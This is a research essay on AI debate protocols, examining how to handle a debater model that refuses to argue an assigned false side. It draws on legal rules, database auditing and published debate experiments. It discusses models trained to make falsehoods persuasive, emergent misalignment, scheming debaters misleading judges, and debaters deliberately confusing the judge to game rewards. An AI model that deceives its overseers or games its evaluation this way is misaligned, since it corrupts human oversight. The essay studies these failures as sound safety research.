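OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on October 29, 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) also reports that the model can take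 a side when asked, and an experimenter who assigns a side is asking explicitly.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to fulfil most requests for a view from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. A model breaks the rule if it declines and explains the drawbacks of height limits instead.

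Whether 91 is prime is a matter of fact, so a debater would also have needed an exemption from the 2025 rule against lying. Users and developers could override that rule, but only with explicit instructions. OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article. The model can supply them without lying, because this user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". These details may have changed since, although Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

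OpenAI ruled out refusal in one situation because refusing would leak information. Suppose a user tries to guess the wording of a model's confidential instruction. If the model refuses only when the guess is right, the refusal confirms the guess, and a persistent user could reconstruct the whole instruction. OpenAI therefore told the model to answer as if it didn't know, even if it had to lie as a last resort. A debater that argues its side instead of refusing also hides what it knows, but it hides this from the judge, whom the debate is supposed to inform, while OpenAI's model keeps a secret from a user who isn't entitled to it.

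The exemption for requested advocacy also has support outside the companies that sell the models. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz treats honesty as a hard constraint with rare exceptions, including playing devil's advocate.

### What training on false advocacy might do

A judge's consent may mean that nobody is deceived in the debate, but a model trained to make false answers convincing could also do so in conversations where nobody has agreed to hear falsehoods.

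*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support both to this worry and to the view that consent matters. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared.

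If debate training works the same way, it may be enough to make clear to the debater throughout training that the judge knows the sides are assigned. But the coding models learned from fixed examples, not from rewards for persuasion, so this is only a guess. Researchers could test it directly by training some debaters on assigned sides and others on sides they chose, then comparing how often each group deceives users in ordinary conversation.

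Researchers can't avoid the problem by giving all the false sides to a separate model that they never release, because in actual use they don't know which sides are false.

### Barristers and the cab-rank rule

English barristers work under a rule much like a ban on refusals. Under the cab-rank rule, a self-employed barrister must accept a case in their field if they are free and the fee is proper, even if they dislike the client or think the client is guilty.

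The best-known defence of the principle comes from Thomas Erskine, who represented Thomas Paine in December 1792 when the government prosecuted him for seditious libel over the second part of *Rights of Man*. Erskine lost his post as the Prince of Wales's attorney general for taking the case. He told the jury that an advocate who refuses a case because of what he thinks of the charge or the defence "assumes the character of the judge". The greater the advocate's reputation, Erskine argued, the more his refusal turns "the heavy influence of perhaps a mistaken opinion" against the accused.

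Erskine was describing how a refusal reveals the advocate's opinion of the case. The more often an advocate is right, the more a refusal should count against the client, and the more harm it does when the advocate is wrong. If no barrister may refuse a case because they disbelieve the client, taking a case reveals nothing about what the barrister thinks of it. In practice, barristers can get round the rule by claiming to be busy. Having an advocate also doesn't guarantee a careful hearing. Paine's jury convicted him without waiting for the prosecution to reply to Erskine's speech.

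Barristers are also required to do less than an AI debater, because they may not mislead the court. If a client privately admits the crime but pleads not guilty, the barrister may test the prosecution's evidence and argue that it is too weak to convict, but may not suggest that the client didn't do it. A debater assigned to argue that 91 is prime has to make that kind of false claim.

A debate protocol could follow the bar's example more closely by letting a debater attack its opponent's case without asserting its own. The debater could then write, "My opponent hasn't shown that 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself." That criticism is fair if the opponent has only pointed out that most numbers aren't prime, but it fails once the opponent writes 7 × 13 = 91. An attentive judge might also notice that the debater never claims its own answer is true, and draw the same conclusion as from a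 refusal.

### Scoring the argument but not the choice

Roger's *Open consultancy* contains a version of the rule that the judge should ignore what a model's conduct reveals, but applies it to the model's choice of side, not to a refusal. During training, the consultant earns more reward the more convincing the judge finds its argument. Afterwards, researchers take whatever answer it picks as final.

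If training leads the consultant to pick the true answer nearly every time, a judge who learns this could trust the consultant completely and give every argument the maximum score. Training would then stall, as it does when an opponent's refusal guarantees a win. Roger therefore proposes that the judge score each argument as in ordinary consultancy, without treating the consultant's choice of side as evidence.

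This keeps the information, because the consultant's choice still becomes the final answer in actual use. Researchers could treat a debater's refusal the same way. The judge would score the other debater's argument as if nobody had refused, so a good argument would still score higher than a bad one, and the researchers would decide separately what to conclude from the refusal.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 persuasion experiments, objected in a comment on the essay that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Khan could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational (a ratio of two whole numbers) or that it is irrational, which is true. A judge who isn't an expert might accept either argument alone, but in a debate would see both and have to choose. Khan added that where false answers are more convincing, assigning sides at random is better than letting the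 model choose, because a scheming model would take every chance to mislead the judge.

Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, largely because the way arguments interact matters. Roger thought experiments were needed to find out when this starts to matter and on which tasks. Roger also thought researchers should be able to identify the kinds of questions on which the judge's scores are uninformative, and so avoid the cases where random assignment does better.

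Khan's objection is a serious problem for a judge who ignores refusals. When one debater refuses, the judge hears only the other debater's argument, with no rebuttal. The debate has become a consultancy, the format in which Michael and colleagues found human judges less accurate. Telling the judge to ignore the refusal doesn't supply the missing rebuttal, though the loss of accuracy may be smaller after a refusal because the debater still arguing usually has the true answer.

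Another commenter, one of the experimenters who had assigned sides in earlier debates, worried that judges would stop paying attention once a model became reasonably trustworthy. The commenter suggested concentrating supervision on the cases the model gets wrong, which would bring the odds that its answer is right closer to even. Unlike Roger's judge, who has to act as if the odds were even, this judge would have nothing to ignore, because the odds really would be close to even. Researchers could do the same with refusals by showing the judge equal numbers of refused true sides and refused false sides, but only on questions whose answers they already knew.

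### Can jurors ignore a defendant's silence?

American courts have long told jurors to ignore a defendant's refusal to testify. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a man on trial for murder chose not to testify. The judge told the jurors that they could draw unfavourable conclusions about facts the defendant could reasonably be expected to explain, and the prosecutor remarked that the victim couldn't tell her side of the story and the defendant wouldn't. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that neither prosecutors nor judges may present silence as evidence of guilt, because this would penalize defendants for using a constitutional right. In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), the court also required judges to tell jurors not to hold a defendant's silence against him, if the defendant asks.

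Jurors often fail to follow instructions to disregard evidence. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined the results of 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts, though jurors may have complied better when the judge explained why it was inadmissible.

Roger's rule is subtler because the judge must use an argument while ignoring the choice behind it. Wissler and Saks tested a similarly fine distinction in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (1985). They told mock jurors to use a defendant's earlier convictions only to decide whether to believe his testimony. Despite this instruction, the convictions made the jurors more likely to find him guilty but didn't change how credible they thought he was.

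In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) used earlier mock-jury experiments, data from real trials and a new simulation with 400 participants. Bellin concluded that refusing to testify harms defendants substantially, to a degree comparable to having a criminal record.

Model judges might follow an instruction to ignore refusals more reliably than jurors would, or less. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same judge two versions of a transcript, one in which a debater refuses and one in which its speech is missing because of a technical fault. If the judge follows the instruction, its verdicts should be the same on average. But the instruction is harder to explain to a model judge than to a jury, because researchers can't honestly say that refusals are uninformative if 88% of refused sides are false.

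England abandoned the strict rule in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. Courts and juries may now draw "such inferences as appear proper" when a defendant declines to testify, or relies in court on a fact they didn't mention to the police but reasonably could have. But they can't convict on that inference alone. Under an equivalent rule for debates, the judge could count a refusal as evidence, but could rule against the refuser only if something in the arguments also supported the verdict.

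*The Right of Silence*, a Home Office study by Bucke, Street and Brown (2000), examined the effect on police interviews. The share of suspects who refused to answer some or all questions fell from 23% to 16%, while the share who confessed hardly changed. The pressure to speak apparently made more suspects talk but did not make more of them confess.

### Would a right to refuse help the truthful side?

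Seidmann and Stein (2000) offered a reason why pressure to speak might backfire. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, they argued that the right protects innocent suspects even if none of them ever uses it, because it gives guilty suspects an alternative to lying.

Suppose the police question 200 suspects, half of them guilty, and every innocent suspect truthfully claims to have been at home. If jurors treat silence as a confession, the guilty suspects all make the same claim, and only half the alibis are true. If jurors may not hold silence against anyone, guilty suspects who fear that a witness will expose their lie are safer saying nothing. If 60 of them stay silent, jurors hear 140 alibis, of which 100 (71%) are true, so an innocent suspect who can't prove an alibi is easier to believe.

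This is the reverse of unravelling, in which sellers who can't lie reveal the truth because buyers are suspicious of silence. Guilty suspects can lie, so the same suspicion makes them invent alibis.

The argument applies to debaters only if a debater on the false side does better by refusing than by lying, and in a debate between two models it usually doesn't. A silent defendant can still go free because the prosecution has to prove its case, but neither debater has that protection. Suppose a debater on the false side wins 30% of the time by arguing. If it refuses and the judge ignores the refusal, the judge hears only the case for the true answer and might reject that answer only 15% of the time. The debater therefore keeps arguing and imitating a truthful one.

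A suspect also risks more by telling a lie that a witness could expose than by staying silent, but a debater that loses earns 0 whether or not the judge catches it lying. Researchers could change this by fining debaters for exposed falsehoods. If the judge catches the debater in 40% of its debates, a fine of 0.375 lowers the expected reward for arguing to 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15, the same as for refusing, and any larger fine makes refusing the better choice. But the judge would have to decide what counts as a falsehood, and might fine a debater for a true claim that the judge didn't understand.

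Refusing can be safe in consultancy, because a judge who has heard no argument and draws no conclusion from the refusal can only guess at random, which gives the refuser a 50% chance of winning. In the earlier mix, four-fifths of the questions are ordinary and the judge usually accepts the true answer, while the rest are misleading and the judge usually accepts the false one. On ordinary questions, consultants with the false side now refuse and those with the true side argue, as Seidmann and Stein would predict. On misleading questions, they do the reverse. So 80% of the sides that consultants argue are true, compared with 50% when nobody may refuse.

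But a judge who follows Roger's rule can't use this information. The jurors in Seidmann and Stein's argument believe an alibi more readily because they know many guilty suspects keep quiet. Roger's judge must assess each argument as if the consultant had no choice. That judge is right only 56% of the time, down from 62.5% when nobody refuses, because half of the verdicts are now coin tosses. A judge who accepted every side a consultant argued, and tossed a coin after a refusal, would be right 65% of the time at first. But consultants with false sides would learn that arguing always wins and stop refusing.

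On the misleading questions, a different assumption fails, namely that truthful speakers never do better by staying silent. Seidmann and Stein can expect innocent suspects to speak because the evidence will tend to support them. But on these questions, the consultants with the true answer are again the ones that refuse, because a coin toss gives them a better chance than arguing does. A right to refuse therefore helps the truthful side only where the truth is already easier to defend.

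### Lawyers who find an appeal hopeless

American courts have also had to decide what to do when a lawyer doesn't want to argue an assigned case. In *Anders v. California* (1967), the lawyer appointed to handle a convicted man's appeal wrote to the court that the appeal had no merit and filed no brief. The man asked for another lawyer, but the court refused, so he argued the appeal himself and lost.

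The Supreme Court held that the lawyer's letter wasn't enough. A lawyer who has studied a case and finds the appeal wholly frivolous may ask to withdraw, but must also file a brief identifying anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The client receives a copy and can add points. The appeals court then examines the whole case, and if it finds any arguable point, it must give the client a lawyer to argue the appeal.

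A debate protocol could similarly require a debater to present the best material for its side before declining to argue. In a debate about a short story, the debater would list the passages that seem to favour its answer, without claiming that the answer is correct. The judge could then weigh those passages against the opponent's case, and the opponent could respond to them. The hardest part to copy is the court's own examination of the record, since researchers use debate because the judge can't examine all the evidence.

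The lawyer's request to withdraw also reveals the lawyer's opinion of the appeal. California later adopted a different procedure, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000). The lawyer summarises the case, asks the court to review the record and gives no opinion on whether the appeal has merit. But a judge who knows the procedure can guess why the lawyer has filed a summary instead of an argument.

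## Letting a debater decline without revealing the answer

If a judge sees a refusal and can guess the reason, the judge learns something about the answer, whatever the rules are. The remaining designs try to prevent this by changing when a debater declines, who finds out, or how often a refusal takes effect. Researchers have tested versions of one design, in which a debater chooses its side, and Khan and colleagues occasionally hid a refusal from the judge. Otherwise, nobody appears to have tried these designs in debate. Database designers faced a similar problem earlier, and one of their solutions shows what condition a refusal must meet to reveal nothing.

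### A refusal that reveals a salary

Some databases answer questions about groups of people but keep individual records secret. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* explain that before answering, such a database has to check whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a record. If it would, the database refuses to answer.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a database protects the salaries of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, who all earn different amounts. A user asks for the highest salary of the four and learns that it is £90,000. The user then asks for the highest among Ana, Ben and Cleo.

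If the true answer is £70,000, giving it would show that Dan earns £90,000, so the database refuses. If the true answer is £90,000, giving it would show only that Dan earns less than £90,000, so the database answers. A user who knows how the database works can therefore conclude from a refusal that Dan earns £90,000.

The solution is for the database to decide whether to refuse without looking at the salaries. It uses only the questions and its earlier answers, which the user also knows. Since some possible answer to the second question would reveal Dan's salary, the database refuses whatever the true answer is. The user could have predicted this, so the refusal reveals nothing about the salaries. Kenthapadi and colleagues called the method simulatable because the user could simulate the decision. However, the database also withholds harmless answers. If each of the four people is equally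 likely to be the top earner, the second answer would have been harmless three times out of four.

A debater's refusal reveals nothing if the judge could have predicted it from the question and the rules. A developer could publish a list of topics, such as poisonous gases, on which debaters decline to argue either side. If a debater then declined a question about mixing cleaning products with bleach, the judge would learn only that the topic was on the list.

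A rule that keeps refusals from revealing the answer cannot let a debater decline on the grounds that it thinks its side is false. Refusals that depend on the debater's belief about its side reveal that belief to any judge who sees them and knows what prompts them. A judge who could predict those refusals would already know which answer the debater believed.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different method, an auditing system that works out everything each refusal reveals and takes it into account when deciding whether to answer later questions. Researchers running debates could do the same. For example, after a debater refused to argue that 91 is prime, they wouldn't ask the same judge whether 91 has exactly two divisors.

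The people running the debates could also check for leaks afterward, which database designers call offline auditing. They would give a simple program a list of who refused, but none of the arguments, and see whether it could pick the right answers more often than chance. As with databases, this would detect a leak only after it had happened.

### Declining before the coin toss

A debater could decide whether to take part before it knows which side it will get:

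1. The debater sees the question and both answers.
2. It accepts or declines the question.
3. A coin toss assigns the sides, whatever the debater decided.
4. If the debater declined, another model takes its place.

Under this proposal, declining says nothing about whether the assigned side is right. Let x be the probability that the first answer is true, given that the debater declined. The coin assigns each answer to the debater's place half the time, so the assigned side is true with probability

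x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

whatever x is.

The decision to decline can still reveal which answer is true, because the debater saw both answers before making it. Suppose a model declines 40% of questions when it believes the answer is yes but only 10% when it believes the answer is no, perhaps because "yes" often means confirming that something dangerous would work. If both beliefs are equally common, the model believes the answer is yes for 80% of the questions it declines. If each belief is right 90% of the time, the answer to a declined question is yes 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The judge therefore shouldn't find out that a debater declined, even though sides are assigned at random.

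A debater that wants to win gains little by declining before the toss. Against a copy of itself, its chance of winning at that point is one half, no matter how much easier one side is to defend, so it accepts every question as long as the payoff for declining, c, is below 0.5.

Consultants are different. In the earlier example of ordinary and misleading questions, a consultant's average chance of persuading the judge, before the toss, is 0.5 on an ordinary question. On a misleading question, the judge accepts the true answer 35% of the time and the false one 70%, so the average is 0.525. With c set at 0.51, the consultant would decline all the ordinary questions and accept all the misleading ones.

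To be sure of never defending a falsehood, an honest debater would have to decline every question whose answer it knows, since the coin might assign it the wrong side. It would then debate only questions on which it had little knowledge to offer the judge. It might also accept a question and then refuse after seeing its side, so researchers would still need a rule for later refusals. But a model that has agreed to argue whichever side the coin assigns may have less reason to regard doing so as lying.

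If researchers drop declined questions instead of finding a replacement, the results can be misleading. Suppose the judge would be right on 85% of 700 easy questions and 55% of 300 hard ones, or 76% overall. If debaters decline 200 of the hard questions, the judge's accuracy on the rest is 81%, even though the judge hasn't improved.

### Hiding the refusal from the judge

Researchers could instead let a debater refuse after seeing its side, but hide the refusal from the judge. Khan and colleagues did this on a small scale: when Claude 2.1 refused to revise an argument, they used its earlier draft. A more general version would have another model take over the refused side, but this remains a proposal.

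The replacement could still reveal the refusal. If it argues worse than the original debater, the judge will hear weaker arguments mainly for false sides. If it has a recognisable style, the judge may learn that the side with that style is usually false. Researchers could hide the difference in style by replacing both debaters whenever either refuses. They would also have to hide the refusal from the opponent, who might mention it.

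A debater's reason to refuse depends on how researchers reward it for the replacement's debate. If it receives a fixed reward, it still refuses whenever debating has a lower expected reward. If it receives the replacement's result, it gains by refusing only when the replacement is more likely to win. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains nothing by handing its side to an equally persuasive model, because that model also has a 10% chance. With such a replacement, an honest debater could avoid arguing for a falsehood without losing reward, and a debater that refused only to avoid losing couldn't improve its result.

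Discarding the whole debate would be simpler, but it changes the mix of questions that remain. Suppose debaters know the answers to 600 questions and have no view on another 400. If nobody refused, the judge would be right on 80% of the questions the debaters know and 50% of the others, or 68% overall. Now suppose the debader on the false side refuses on 80% of the questions it knows, and nobody refuses on the other 400. Discarding the refused debates leaves 120 questions the debaters know and 400 they don't, so the judge's accuracy falls to 57%.

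The bias therefore makes the judge appear worse in this example, while dropping hard questions before the toss made the judge appear better. Researchers who keep only the completed debates can't tell whether they are overestimating or underestimating the judge. They could find out by recording the discarded questions and rerunning those debates with models that don't refuse.

Discarding debates during training also gives debaters a way to avoid losses. If the training method compares each reward with the average, a discarded debate changes nothing, just as earning exactly the average would. When copies of one model debate each other, the average is 0.5, so discarding is equivalent to setting c at 0.5, where the weaker side always does better by refusing.

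### Making some debaters argue anyway

A Go program that resigns hopeless games saves computing time, but if it resigns too early, it gives up games it could have won and the mistake goes undetected. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero (2017) by having it play against itself, it disabled resignation in 10% of the games to measure how often a side that would have resigned went on to win. It then automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep these wrongful resignations below 5%. Each round of training had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 served as a check.

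Researchers could check refusals in the same way. Suppose debaters refuse 2,000 times in a set of debates with known answers. The researchers choose 200 of the refusals at random and make those debaters argue, without telling the judge. The results might be:

| | Debater wins | Debater loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side is true | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Side is false | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

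The debaters win 15% of these debates. Given the size of the sample, the win rate for all refusals is probably between 10% and 20%. In the 1,800 debates where the researchers accepted the refusal, the debaters therefore gave up roughly 180 to 360 wins.

Unlike the rules of Go, a debate judge can name the wrong winner. Of the 30 debaters that won, 18 were defending a false answer, so letting them refuse would have prevented 18 mistakes by the judge. Refusing is harmful when the debater's side is true, as it was in 20 debates, or 10% of the sample. Arguing would have won 12 of those debates, while the judge would have rejected the true answer in the other eight anyway. Researchers without an answer key could count the 30 wins but couldn't tell which winning answers were true. If they adjusted the rules to bring wins below 5% of the sample, they would encourage debaters to defend persuasive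 falsehoods as well as truths.

The check doesn't change whether a debater does better by refusing. If researchers override a share g of refusals, a debater that refuses earns (1 − g)c + gp on average, where p is its chance of winning. This is more than p whenever c is more than p, which is the same condition as without the check. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, overriding a tenth of refusals lowers the average reward for refusing only from 0.3 to 0.28.

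It would, however, give debaters some practice at arguments they would otherwise avoid. A debater that always tried to refuse to defend the true answer about birthdays would still have to defend it one time in ten, and might learn to explain it better. The models that Che and colleagues trained on trivia questions lost this practice when they stopped answering.

The researchers would also need the debaters to try to win even when made to argue a side they had refused. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves the same way whether or not it could resign, but a debater that refused on principle might argue badly when forced. The check would then make its refusals seem more justified than they were. In the 90% of cases where the refusal stood, it would still reveal as much as before unless the researchers also hid it.

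### A limited number of passes

Another proposal is to give each debater a fixed number of passes for a series of debates. Suppose a debater has one pass, which scores 0.5. It learns its chance of winning at the start of each debate, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

In the last debate, it should pass whenever its chance is below 0.5. If it still has the pass at that point, its expected reward is 0.625, because half the time it passes for 0.5 and half the time it argues with an average chance of 0.75. Without the pass, it would expect 0.5. Saving the pass for the last debate is therefore worth 0.125, so in the debate before, the debater should use it only if its chance is below 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Repeating the calculation for longer series gives these thresholds:

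| Debates left, including this one | Use the only pass if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

A debater with one pass and ten debates left saves the pass for a side that is very hard to defend. The judge therefore sees fewer refusals than under unlimited passes, but if true sides are generally easier to defend, an early refusal is stronger evidence that the side is false. By the last debate, the debater has no reason to save the pass and may use it even when the two sides are almost evenly matched. To interpret a pass, the judge would need to know how many debates and passes were left.

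The limit also prevents an honest debater from declining every false side. If a coin flip assigns the debater's side in each of ten debates, the debater gets the false side five times on average, and has a 99% chance of getting it more than once. With a single pass, it would usually have to defend several answers it knew to be false, or break the rules.

### Letting one debater choose its side

Researchers can remove one debater's reason to refuse by letting it choose its side. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, the protagonist defends the answer it prefers and the antagonist has to argue against that answer.

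Both debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The protagonist's answer was right for 88% of questions about articles that the judge couldn't read, 84% of text questions without an article, and 71% of questions with images.

Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy, which has no antagonist. When an antagonist opposed the model's preferred answer, the judge agreed with it less often, and so was somewhat less accurate when that answer was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, consultancy gave higher accuracy on the questions about articles. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, while weaker judges did worse in debate.

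Whether the judge is more accurate overall in debate or consultancy depends on how often the preferred answer is right. Suppose that in consultancy a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while in debate it accepts 85% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment. If the preferred answer is right 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 83% in consultancy and 79% in debate. Debate gives higher accuracy only if the preferred answer is right less than 75% of the time. Even when its accuracy is lower, debate may still be better for training, since the judge would reward wrong answers less often.

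Kenton and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides rather than letting them choose. They asked the model each question directly, then went back to the finished debates and labelled whichever debater had defended the model's direct answer as the protagonist. The judge had read an ordinary debate without knowing which debater this was, so the label couldn't influence the verdict. They suggested a fully open version, in which both debaters choose and may pick the same answer, for future work.

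If the judge knew which debater had chosen its answer, it could accept the protagonist's answer without reading the debate and be right as often as the protagonist. It would then learn almost nothing more from the antagonist's refusal. The antagonist is a copy of the protagonist, so it probably disbelieves its side in nearly every debate, and the judge could have predicted that it would want to refuse. If the judge didn't know, the refusal would identify the antagonist and so reveal the protagonist's choice.

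A protagonist that wants to win would choose the answer the judge is more likely to accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, because they told the models choosing a side that their goal was to convince the judge. The opponent automatically got the other side.

The models often abandoned their earlier views to suit the judge that Carro and colleagues described to them. GPT-4o and o3 did so more often when they were about to face an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so more often in consultancy. But the researchers told the actual judge to be objective and didn't give it those views. The experiment therefore shows which side the models chose for such a judge, but not whether the choice would have helped them win. The questions were also matters of opinion, so the results don't show how often a model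 would abandon a factually correct answer.

In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Alice chose her own answers and learned to give correct ones even against her instructions. This supports letting the protagonist choose its own answer if the judge can follow the mathematics. On a question like the one about birthdays, where the false answer is more convincing, the same reward would favour the false answer.

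In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the second debater also had a choice, since the critic could agree with the proposer. When critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed an incorrect solution rather than invented an objection to a correct one. An antagonist that had to object would have given the judge a case against those incorrect solutions, but it would also have had to argue against every correct solution, which is what makes an honest debater want to refuse.

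### When the judge leaves a debate undecided

Some protocols let the judge decline to choose a winner, which is different from letting a debater decline to argue. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to let a debate end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so that the judge wouldn't have to choose a winner. The plan was meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so long or complicated that the opponent can't find the error in them.

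When a judge leaves a debate undecided, it is responding to the arguments it has heard, so the outcome needn't reveal what either debater believes. A debater's refusal, however, can reveal its belief before anyone has argued. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists a model's refusal to argue for the incorrect answer among the problems its experiments were meant to avoid. The judge in those experiments always picked one of two answers, so they didn't test undecided verdicts.

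A debater could exploit this option if the reward for an undecided debate were higher than for a loss. Suppose each side receives 0.5 when the debate is undecided. A debater with a 10% chance of winning could make its argument so confusing that the judge gives up, and receive the same reward as for refusing at c = 0.5. The judge might not be able to tell that the confusion was deliberate. If both sides received 0 for an undecided debate, a debater that expected to lose would gain nothing by confusing the judge, but one that was certain to lose could deny its opponent a win without reducing its own reward.

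Training the judge might help it recognise this tactic. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers trained a judge on questions with known answers while they trained the debaters, and its accuracy on unseen questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Similar training could include debates where one side deliberately confuses the argument, so the judge learns to rule against that side instead of leaving the debate undecided.
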